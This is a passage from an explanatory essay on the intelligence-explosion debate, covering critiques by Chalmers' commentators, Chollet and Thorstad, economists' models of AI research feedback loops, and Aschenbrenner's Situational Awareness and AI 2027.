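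Kurzweil answered in the same magazine a week later. He denied that software had stood still, citing a standard planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. He also argued that the brain cannot be as intricate as Allen and Greaves supposed. The compressed human genome holds about 50 million bytes of information, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. This is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a few basic patterns many times.

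Kurzweil's estimate sets an upper limit only on the brain's initial design, because a person then learns for decades. Even so, he anticipated how AI later developed. A fairly short program can train a language model with billions of adjustable numbers, and the model gets nearly all its knowledge from data. Such models also learn in the order Allen and Greaves recommended, with general knowledge first and specialised training afterwards. They can easily answer the question about the tightrope walker, and their developers built them without a detailed theory of human cognition.

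This objection therefore does not refute the equivalence premise, which looks much stronger in 2026 than it did in 2011. Allen and Greaves were wrong about which science AI would need, but their idea of a brake can still apply to AI research itself, as an objection to amplification.

### The commentators on Chalmers

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers' paper. By Chalmers' count, about four wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, eleven or so leaned that way or were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in any detail.

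Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, argued from the mathematics of computation, in which some problems cannot be solved by any ordinary computer program, however long it runs. He claimed that humans belong to a higher class of machine that can solve such problems, and that no program in the lower class can create a machine in the higher one. Chalmers replied that even if people and AI both belong to the lower class, that class would include minds from a mouse's to Einstein's, and nobody has shown that Einstein's is near the top. He added that a program could direct physical processes outside itself, and so build a machine that was not an ordinary computer.

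The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design something more intelligent. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce intelligence without that knowledge. The success of language models has since supported his answer. Other commentators stressed the importance of understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers thought developers could build these in, for example by putting an AI in a robot among other intelligent systems.

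Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter. Average scores on intelligence tests were already rising by about three points a decade, and culture was developing too, so he argued that humanity would eventually reach superintelligence without any explosion. Chalmers pointed out that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would be an enormous gain but far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a person.

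Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, came closest to the core of the argument when he objected that the improvements might keep shrinking, so that their total approached a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out, since each machine in his series must exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. But the definitions don't guarantee that anyone can build the next machine. Chalmers accepted that this was the real question, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

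He had heard the best challenge to it from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Suppose we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so this "superteacher" could train an even better one, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this, probably because pupils' brains limit how much even the best teacher can achieve. The argument has the same form as Good's, so that form alone can't make Good's conclusion credible. We also need a reason to think that designing AI has no such limit. One plausible reason is that AI designers can change the AI itself, which is the equivalent of changing the pupil's brain.

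Equivalence and extension withstood the criticism. Nobody refuted amplification either, but Chalmers himself said he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible.

### Chollet on environments and science

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" in November 2017. He denied that a brain's intelligence can simply be increased. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that every intelligence is specialised. The human mind is suited to human life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long. He also thought that our environment limits what we can do with our brains. Many people with exceptional scores on intelligence tests lead ordinary lives, and Einstein would have achieved little if he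 had grown up alone in the wild. Chollet argued that most of our problem-solving ability lies outside our heads, in language, books and institutions, so a more intelligent machine would soon come up against the limits of its surroundings.

His other argument appealed to self-improving systems that already exist. Science is one, because it produces better tools, which help scientists do more science. Yet he judged that physics had progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years and their computers became vastly faster. He argued that exponentially growing effort had produced only linear progress because each field had used up its easier discoveries, researchers found it harder to keep track of one another's work, and students needed longer training.

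Yudkowsky's reply, which MIRI published that December, dealt with the theorem first. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which are pure disorder. We live in one very regular world, so a mind can be good at a huge range of the problems that actually come up. Evolution adapted people to life on the savannah, yet they have walked on the moon. He also thought Chollet was comparing the wrong minds. Differences between people are small, so luck and surroundings may well decide which of them succeed, but no improvement in a chimpanzee's surroundings would make it a physicist. He repeated his earlier point to Hanson that the record of science covers only researchers whose brains stay the same.

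The reply about chimpanzees is convincing, but the one about science is incomplete. Better brains would still face harder problems, and the outcome depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Chollet's own figures allow a rough estimate. If research effort doubles every 17.5 years while the rate of progress stays constant, then each 17.5 years' worth of progress doubles the effort the next discovery requires. Suppose AI multiplied research effort by a thousand overnight, effort then stayed at that level, and progress was proportional to effort. Science would make a century's worth of progress in about 16 months. The next 75 years' worth would take more than 24 years, and by then progress would have slowed to about its old rate. Even Chollet's steep diminishing returns are therefore compatible with a burst of very fast progress, though not with a lasting explosion.

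Chollet's description of AI as narrowly specialised fitted the systems of 2017 better than it fits today's. In 2019 he published a set of visual puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only about 5% of them, but in December 2024 its o3 model solved about three quarters of a hidden set. Chollet's objection therefore does not refute Extension, since AI+ does not have to excel at every conceivable problem. Amplification remains in doubt, because the record of science is evidence against the proportionality thesis, at least for researchers whose own brains stay the same.

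### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad disputes the proportionality thesis. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect the rapid growth that an intelligence explosion would then require. That growth would have to continue while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

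He begins by observing that good ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond that people have fished for years. A billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly. Machines would be looking for the same ideas, so replacing human researchers would not remove the problem.

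Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine tenths of the work in a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Hardware improvements also face physical and financial limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they use too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

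Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains.

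These points weaken the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom gave. Turing worked when computing was new and its easiest discoveries had not yet been made, so his success can't show that proportionality would last through many generations of machines. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, or that the machines he designed could design anything.

Thorstad notes, against Bostrom, that the effort behind each doubling of chip performance rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the doublings did not come from constant effort. This correction weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad suggests. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over that period, so the effort per additional transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If ability were proportional to the number of transistors, Bostrom's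 formula would still produce an explosion. But ability may not be proportional to hardware, which is a more serious problem for Bostrom. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of ability, that amount took 18 times as much effort by 2014, and the formula no longer produces an explosion.

The dispute about growth is therefore partly about scales. *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a similar point from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, a sceptic, that growth which looks exponential on one measure can look ordinary on another. Thorstad's chess example shows how the choice of scale can mislead. Even if ratings rise only linearly, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Progress can also come from new designs, not just more computing power. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved protein-folding predictions mainly through a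 new design.

### The replies to Thorstad

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the singularity*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad's own example of a bottleneck supports them. A research process that became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating would not be an intelligence explosion in his sense, but it would still do a decade's work in a year. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but rapid self-improvement credible.

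Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong version, with evidence on machine learning and a mathematical model. In the model's default version, doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A commenter on their announcement objected that identical copies lack the different ideas and training that new colleagues bring. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could work on different problems, retrain and develop ideas of their own, whereas a company that kept hiring people would have to settle for less and less able ones. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Copying probably works well at first and then less well, and a model that leaves out this decline will overestimate how quickly research speeds up.

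Physical limits are less of a problem for a software intelligence explosion, which would run on existing chips. Thorstad suspects that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of how quickly algorithms improve suggests that AI developers had not yet reached that point. The explosion could continue even as ideas got harder to find, provided that research effort grew faster than the difficulty. Economists have tried to measure which grows faster by estimating the returns to research.

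Thorstad shows that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gave enough support for amplification, though he does not claim to have proved it false, and he does not challenge equivalence or extension. The lack of support also weakens Bostrom's case for danger. A slower takeoff would give rival projects time to catch up and governments time to react. Thorstad thinks that those who still expect a catastrophe must explain how less powerful machines could cause one.

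## Economic models of AI that improves AI, 2017 to 2026

Economists had already studied, for human researchers, whether growing effort can keep up with growing difficulty. Nicholas Bloom of Stanford and three co-authors collected the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which they first circulated in 2017. They split progress into two parts:

growth rate of a technology = number of researchers × research productivity

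Research productivity here means the percentage growth that one researcher produces. The 18-fold rise in the effort behind chip progress, which Thorstad cites against Bostrom, comes from Bloom and his co-authors. Because chips kept improving at the same pace, research productivity in that field fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. They also found sharp declines in a wide range of industries, products and firms.

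Others dispute their reading. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Fort and co-authors, who used more than four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms, if anything, now get more ideas per dollar of research. The two findings could both be true, because a firm can produce as many patents per dollar as before while each one improves an already very good technology by a smaller percentage. To learn how quickly AI research gets harder, we need data on AI rather than an average over farms, drug companies and chip makers.

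### The last task

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added machines to a model of economic growth and asked what happens if machines automate invention. According to New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022), a plain-language account of the model, growth accelerates rapidly if machines can do all the work. If people still have to do some of it, and that part is important enough, growth stays steady.

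The reason is the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad describes. Once machines do nine tenths of the work instantly, improving them at that work saves no more time, and only automating part of the last tenth helps. Research can therefore keep speeding up for a long time if machines regularly take over a share of the remaining work, but it gets no lasting boost if they only improve at what they already do.

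In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus searched national statistics for signs of an explosion. He argued that whether one is coming depends on how easily computers can replace other things. If people readily replace other goods with information products as computing gets cheaper, those products should take up a growing share of spending. If companies readily replace workers with computers, capital should receive a growing share of national income, computers and software should make up more of that capital, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

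Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

His data predate the spread of language models. His tests would also be slow to detect an explosion that began inside an AI company, because the company could automate its own research while most other firms worked much as before. The tests are better at showing whether AI is transforming the whole economy, which Christiano's doubling test also measures.

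### The condition r > 1

The models of a software intelligence explosion apply an equation for human research to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the number of researchers working on it:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·L^λ

The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly the work gets harder. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

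g = A^(−β)·L^λ

This growth rate stays constant only if the two factors balance, which requires *A* to double λ/β times each time *L* doubles. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. With suitable units, we can replace *L* with *A*:

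g = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means *r* is above 1. This is the equation for finite-time growth from Good's day, with *k* equal to 1 + λ − β.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before if *r* is 0.7, and 18% less time if *r* is 1.4.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Time it takes if r = 0.7 | Time it takes if r = 1.4 |
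|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 16 months | 9.8 months |
| 3rd | 22 months | 8.1 months |
| 4th | 29 months | 6.6 months |
| 5th | 39 months | 5.4 months |
| 10th | 174 months | 2.0 months |
| All ten together | 53 years | 4.8 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Work gets harder in both columns because β is positive in both, at 1.43 in the first and 0.71 in the second. In the second column, the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

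The speed of an explosion also depends on λ. If *r* is still 1.4 but λ is 0.5, because many AI researchers get in one another's way, each doubling takes 9% less time than the last, and all ten take 6.7 years.

The initial speed matters too. Automation might add such a large workforce that the first doubling takes two months instead of 12, which would divide every time in the table by six. Even with *r* at 0.7, software would then become 32 times as efficient in about 20 months, and progress would become very slow only after that. As with Chollet's figures for science, an *r* below 1 would rule out a runaway process but could still allow two years of very rapid progress.

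Epoch AI questions whether λ can stay constant in an article on parallel research. Huge numbers of researchers can work in parallel only if they have good ways of dividing up the work, and those ways have to improve as the workforce grows. If they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual result holds. If they lag somewhat behind, an explosion happens more slowly, and if they lag far enough behind, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. On this account, a historical *r* below 1 would still count decisively against an explosion with fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 would not settle whether one would happen.

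### From compute to software

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework of 2023 was an early attempt to put such feedback into a detailed model of takeoff. Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, measured progress in "effective compute", which multiplies the computing power used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms. More money for chips, better chips and better software could each increase it. In the model, as AI took over more tasks, it sped up work on chips and software and made the economy richer, so that companies could spend more on chips.

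Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all intellectual work would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as one able to do a fifth of it. Closing that gap would take four years if effective compute grew tenfold every year, or about 2.7 years if help from AI raised the growth to thirtyfold. The framework let critics change one assumption at a time and see the result, which they could not do with Bostrom's formula. But the size of the gap was largely a guess, and the model had so many parts that it was hard to tell which mattered.

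Later work narrowed the question to software. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth argued that once AI can do all AI research, the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. They relied mainly on Epoch AI researchers' estimates of *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. The estimates were about 1.4 for image recognition programs and 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program. In a follow-up, Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted the evidence for several differences between past research and a software explosion, and used a range for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. They put the chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60%, and more than ten years at about 20%.

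A range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a quick fizzle and an extremely fast explosion. Image recognition is also a fairly small part of AI, and research on it relied mostly on human labour. The greatest difficulty is that computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. Suppose staff and computing power both doubled, efficiency doubled 1.4 times as a result, and the two inputs contributed equally. Doubling the staff alone would then have doubled efficiency only 0.7 times. An apparent *r* of 1.4 would therefore fall to 0.7 once the supply of chips stopped growing, which is the assumption behind a software intelligence explosion.

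### Thinkers and experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. The compute objection is that millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for the same chips. How much this would slow them depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, σ is roughly the percentage by which a cost-conscious company increases its use of the first relative to the second. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a shortage of one matters less and less as the other becomes abundant. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one sets a ceiling. A common formula for research effort *R*, with equal weight on researchers *L* and experimental compute *E*, is:

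R = [½·L^ρ + ½·E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The table shows how much research effort increases when the number of researchers grows but compute stays fixed. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* times *E*.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 |

In the top row, even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could at most double research effort. In the bottom row, a thousandfold increase in researchers multiplies research effort by 266, and an explosion needs little more than the original condition on *r*.

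Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research by fitting two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The baseline version measures experimental input by the amount of research compute, and implies that compute and labour are substitutes. The "frontier experiments" version accounts for how large the most advanced models have become, and implies that compute and labour are complements.

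The same company accounts can suggest either that compute and researchers' labour are substitutes or that they are complements. Suppose that over a year the price of compute falls by a third relative to wages, and a company raises compute's share of its research budget from 50% to 60%. The company is spending a larger share on the input that became cheaper, which suggests that the two are substitutes. But suppose also that the most advanced models now need three times as much compute as a year ago, and that researchers learn something useful only from experiments of about that size. Each useful experiment then costs twice as much as before, relative to wages. By this measure the company is spending a larger share on something that became more expensive, which suggests that the two are complements.

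The disagreement is therefore about whether tricks that work on small models usually work on large ones. If they do, AI researchers can test many ideas with little compute, rather than having to test most of them at full size. Four companies over eleven years provide too little data to settle this, especially since outsiders have to estimate much of what the companies spent.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson calls this the best objection, but argues that thinking and compute are probably easier to substitute for each other in AI research than economists' estimates from other fields suggest. This is plausible up to a point. A company with a thousand times as many researchers could have them plan each experiment for longer, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from the results. But the estimates from other fields mostly cover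 changes far smaller than a thousandfold, so they are weak evidence for either side.

Compute may also limit how useful a discovery is. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithms for the main stage of training had become 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times at the scale of the largest models. Much of the measured progress may therefore have required ever larger training runs. In an extreme case, algorithms that only help in models ten times the size of today's would not help a company with a fixed number of chips. Another explanation is more hopeful for believers in a software explosion. Researchers may have looked for methods suited to large models because their companies kept buying chips, and they might have looked for other methods if their companies had been unable to buy more.

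### How strong is the loop now?

In 2026, nine economists tried to combine these pieces into something AI companies could measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Their condition for an acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

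1. the returns to research, *r*;
2. the proportional rise in research effort when AI becomes one unit more capable;
3. the number of units of capability gained from a given proportional rise in the efficiency of algorithms.

If AI did all the research and research effort rose in proportion to efficiency, the second and third numbers would multiply to 1, and only the condition on *r* would remain. The longer version also applies today, when humans still do much of the work.

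Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples, which gives returns to research (*r*) of 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests of AI. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

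Cunningham and his co-authors had hardly any direct evidence on this middle number, so they made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham's group think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and that research effort rises by less than staff productivity because staff are only one of its inputs. They concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration was not under way, though the loop appeared to be getting stronger.

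The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The next table shows the loop strength, which is the product of the three numbers, for five estimates of algorithmic progress that they cite. Every calculation assumes that research effort triples each year. A loop strength above 1 would mean a self-sustaining acceleration.

| Efficiency of algorithms multiplies each year by | Returns to research | Loop strength if AI makes staff 4 times as productive | If only twice as productive |
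|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (small scale) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 (largest scale) | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Most of the values in the table are well below 1. The lower ones are consistent with Naam's claim that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger. But the loop passes the threshold if the highest estimate of progress and the staff's own estimate of their productivity are both right.

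The 9% is also an average, and the rate may have changed over the 16 points. If Claude had given no benefit for the first eight points and a fourfold benefit over the last eight, the recent figure would be about 17% a point, which is above the threshold. But *r* would be lower than the calculation assumes if research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms have not sped up to match. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

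In October, Karthik Tadepalli reached a more balanced conclusion in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He distinguishes more capable AI, which can take over a larger share of research tasks, from more efficient AI, which can do more of the tasks it has already taken over with the same chips. In his model, a software explosion needs both kinds of improvement to be fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. People would still have to do any tasks AI hadn't learned, and if AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would have to cover more and more work.

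Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for an explosion, but that efficiency is very close to the threshold. When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of his uncertainty about the outcome, more than everything else combined. The 49% reflects how little can be concluded from the data and is not a forecast precise to one percentage point. His result is compatible with the 15% threshold, because he asks whether the trends could support an explosion, while Cunningham and his co-authors mainly ask whether the loop is already strong enough.

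### Garicano and Imas on rising costs

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more sceptical in a November 2026 post, "Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?". According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), they compared AI progress with research spending and found that progress had accelerated, but each unit of it had cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

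Their conclusion is reasonable, but it weakens the case for an explosion less than it may appear to. Ideas getting harder to find means that β is above zero, which is true in both columns of the table of doublings, including the one where progress runs away. To rule out an explosion, β has to be greater than λ. Whether costs per unit rise also depends on the unit. On the Epoch index, if algorithms stay the same, each extra point takes about 17% more training compute than the one before, so the cost per point will rise even if AI research is going extremely well. The acceleration that Garicano and Imas report can't settle the matter either, because spending was also growing, and a company can buy faster progress for years without any feedback.

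*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. In its basic model, more productive research speeds up progress but doesn't affect whether the process amplifies itself. A system can also start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, so a smooth trend line is less reassuring than it looks.

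### Loops through the economy, and loops that stall

All of these calculations can hold the number of chips fixed, but companies keep buying more. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. If better AI earns companies more money, and they spend it on chips that improve AI further, there is a second feedback loop alongside the one through software.

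*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such loops combine. Suppose the software loop and the loop through the economy each have a strength of 0.6. The software loop would fizzle out on its own, but in the simplest case the strengths add up to 1.2 and growth becomes explosive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

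Taken literally, that result has the same weakness as Solomonoff's infinity point, since factories and power stations take time to build. The finding about the threshold is more useful, because it means that software and investment together might sustain an explosion even if software alone can't. The economic loop should be slower and easier for outsiders to see, since companies have to raise the money and build the data centres. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that improvements could also spread between companies, so the industry as a whole might amplify its own progress even if no single company could.

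Loops can also weaken once they have started. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI is good at improving only part of the process. If training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers cut the compute for one of them by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by only about half, because the other step is unchanged. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

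An acceleration might also be narrow. AI learns best where a computer can quickly check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and much of the work of making algorithms more efficient. AI could then get rapidly better at improving AI on measures a computer can quickly check, while making ordinary progress at work that is harder to check, such as running a business. Cunningham and his co-authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might, for example, discover a much better way of learning from few examples, which would quickly make AI better at everything else.

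### Experiments that could decide it

Companies have usually increased their staff and chips together, so more years of the same data won't settle the compute objection. Cunningham and his co-authors propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. Since this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

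Doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to tell the models apart. In the table for σ, it multiplies research effort by 1.33 if the inputs are complements and by 1.46 if they are substitutes, a difference few managers could judge. A larger change would work better, such as a company giving some teams a tenth of the usual compute and leaving everything else the same. The formula predicts that those teams would make 18% of normal progress if σ is 0.5, 32% if it is 1 and 43% if it is 2.

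The company should then test the teams' discoveries in a full-size training run. This would help show which of the two versions in Whitfill and Wu is closer to the truth. If improvements found in small experiments carry over to the largest models, the evidence favors the baseline version, in which a shortage of chips slows progress less. If most of them don't carry over, it favors the frontier version, in which AI researchers would soon be waiting for compute.

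A second trial could measure the number missing from the calibration, the effect of better AI on research. The company would randomly assign some teams an older model and others one that scores eight points higher on the Epoch index. If each point raises research output by 9%, the teams with the better model should get about twice as much done. If the effect is just large enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, they should get about 3.4 times as much done. Even a fairly noisy trial should detect this difference, provided the company measures finished research rather than the teams' own impressions of how fast they are working.

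## Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and the replies, 2024 to 2025

Few politicians or journalists read the economists' models, but many learned about the intelligence explosion from one of two documents written for a wider public. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also left OpenAI in 2024, published the scenario *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. Ivanka Trump recommended *Situational Awareness* online, and Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*.

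OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as a leak. He launched an AGI-focused investment fund alongside the essay, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his view. That financial interest is a reason to check his arithmetic, which he set out in unusual detail.

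### Aschenbrenner's chain of reasoning

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute, the measure used in Davidson's framework. Aschenbrenner thought that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude, or threefold, a year. He estimated that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high school student. Developers had also been "unhobbling" the models, for example by letting them write out their reasoning or use tools.

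He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, which would bring another jump of the same size. Chatbots would become something like remote colleagues, able to do the work of an AI researcher. His two trends give only four orders of magnitude in four years, so his best guess also relied on companies increasing their spending faster than the trend. The comparison with schoolchildren is even looser, as he admitted, because models are much better at some tasks than others.

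Aschenbrenner also argued that we should spread our uncertainty about AGI over orders of magnitude of compute rather than years. Companies can move from million-dollar training runs to hundred-billion-dollar ones only once. If AGI needs a few more orders of magnitude, it will probably come this decade, and if it needs many more, it may be a long way off. He therefore also forecast slower progress in the 2030s if AGI has not arrived by then.

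He next estimated the number of automated researchers. He assumed a fleet of tens of millions of chips by 2027, each costing about a dollar an hour. At OpenAI's prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, so 30 million chips could produce a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. The fleet would then match the thinking of about 170 million people, which he rounded to 200 million. Keeping half the chips for experiments would leave the equivalent of 100 million.

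This calculation assumes that a model able to replace a researcher would cost no more per token than the models of 2024, and that it would need no more words than a person to reach the same result. Chan and colleagues later gave a more cautious estimate of at least millions for a single developer. But Aschenbrenner's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. He supposed that roughly a million times as much research effort would make algorithms improve only ten times as fast. That would fit a decade of progress, or five orders of magnitude, into a year.

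Aschenbrenner thought the shortage of compute for experiments was the most important obstacle. Colleagues at AI companies told him that they could save between two thirds and nine tenths of the compute on most projects if they avoided silly bugs and ran only the most informative experiments. His friend James Bradbury raised a harder objection. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the companies make most of the progress, which suggests that researchers achieve little without chips. Aschenbrenner replied that most academics had worked on other problems, did not know the companies' unpublished methods and could not work at a hundred times human speed. Both explanations fit the facts, so the example does not show how far thinking can replace experiments.

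Aschenbrenner answered the objection about diminishing returns with a rough estimate of the returns to research. Algorithms had become about 100 times as efficient in four years, while the research staff at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. In the economists' notation, that makes *r* equal to 2. But compute was also growing, as it was in Davidson and Eth's evidence. By Aschenbrenner's own trend, training compute grew 100-fold in those years, and if compute for experiments kept pace and mattered as much as staff, *r* for staff alone would be about 0.67. His second answer holds even at this lower value, because a millionfold increase in research effort would produce a very large one-off gain even if the process could not sustain itself.

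He also allowed for a slower start, in which models might speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by three times the following year, and by ten times in 2028 or 2029. He expected the American government to take over the work by then, in a race with China.

### The story of AI 2027

Kokotajlo's co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. They wanted to replace vague talk about AGI with a concrete, month-by-month account. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critical review, calls AI 2027 the most extensive explanation yet of how transformative AI could arise.

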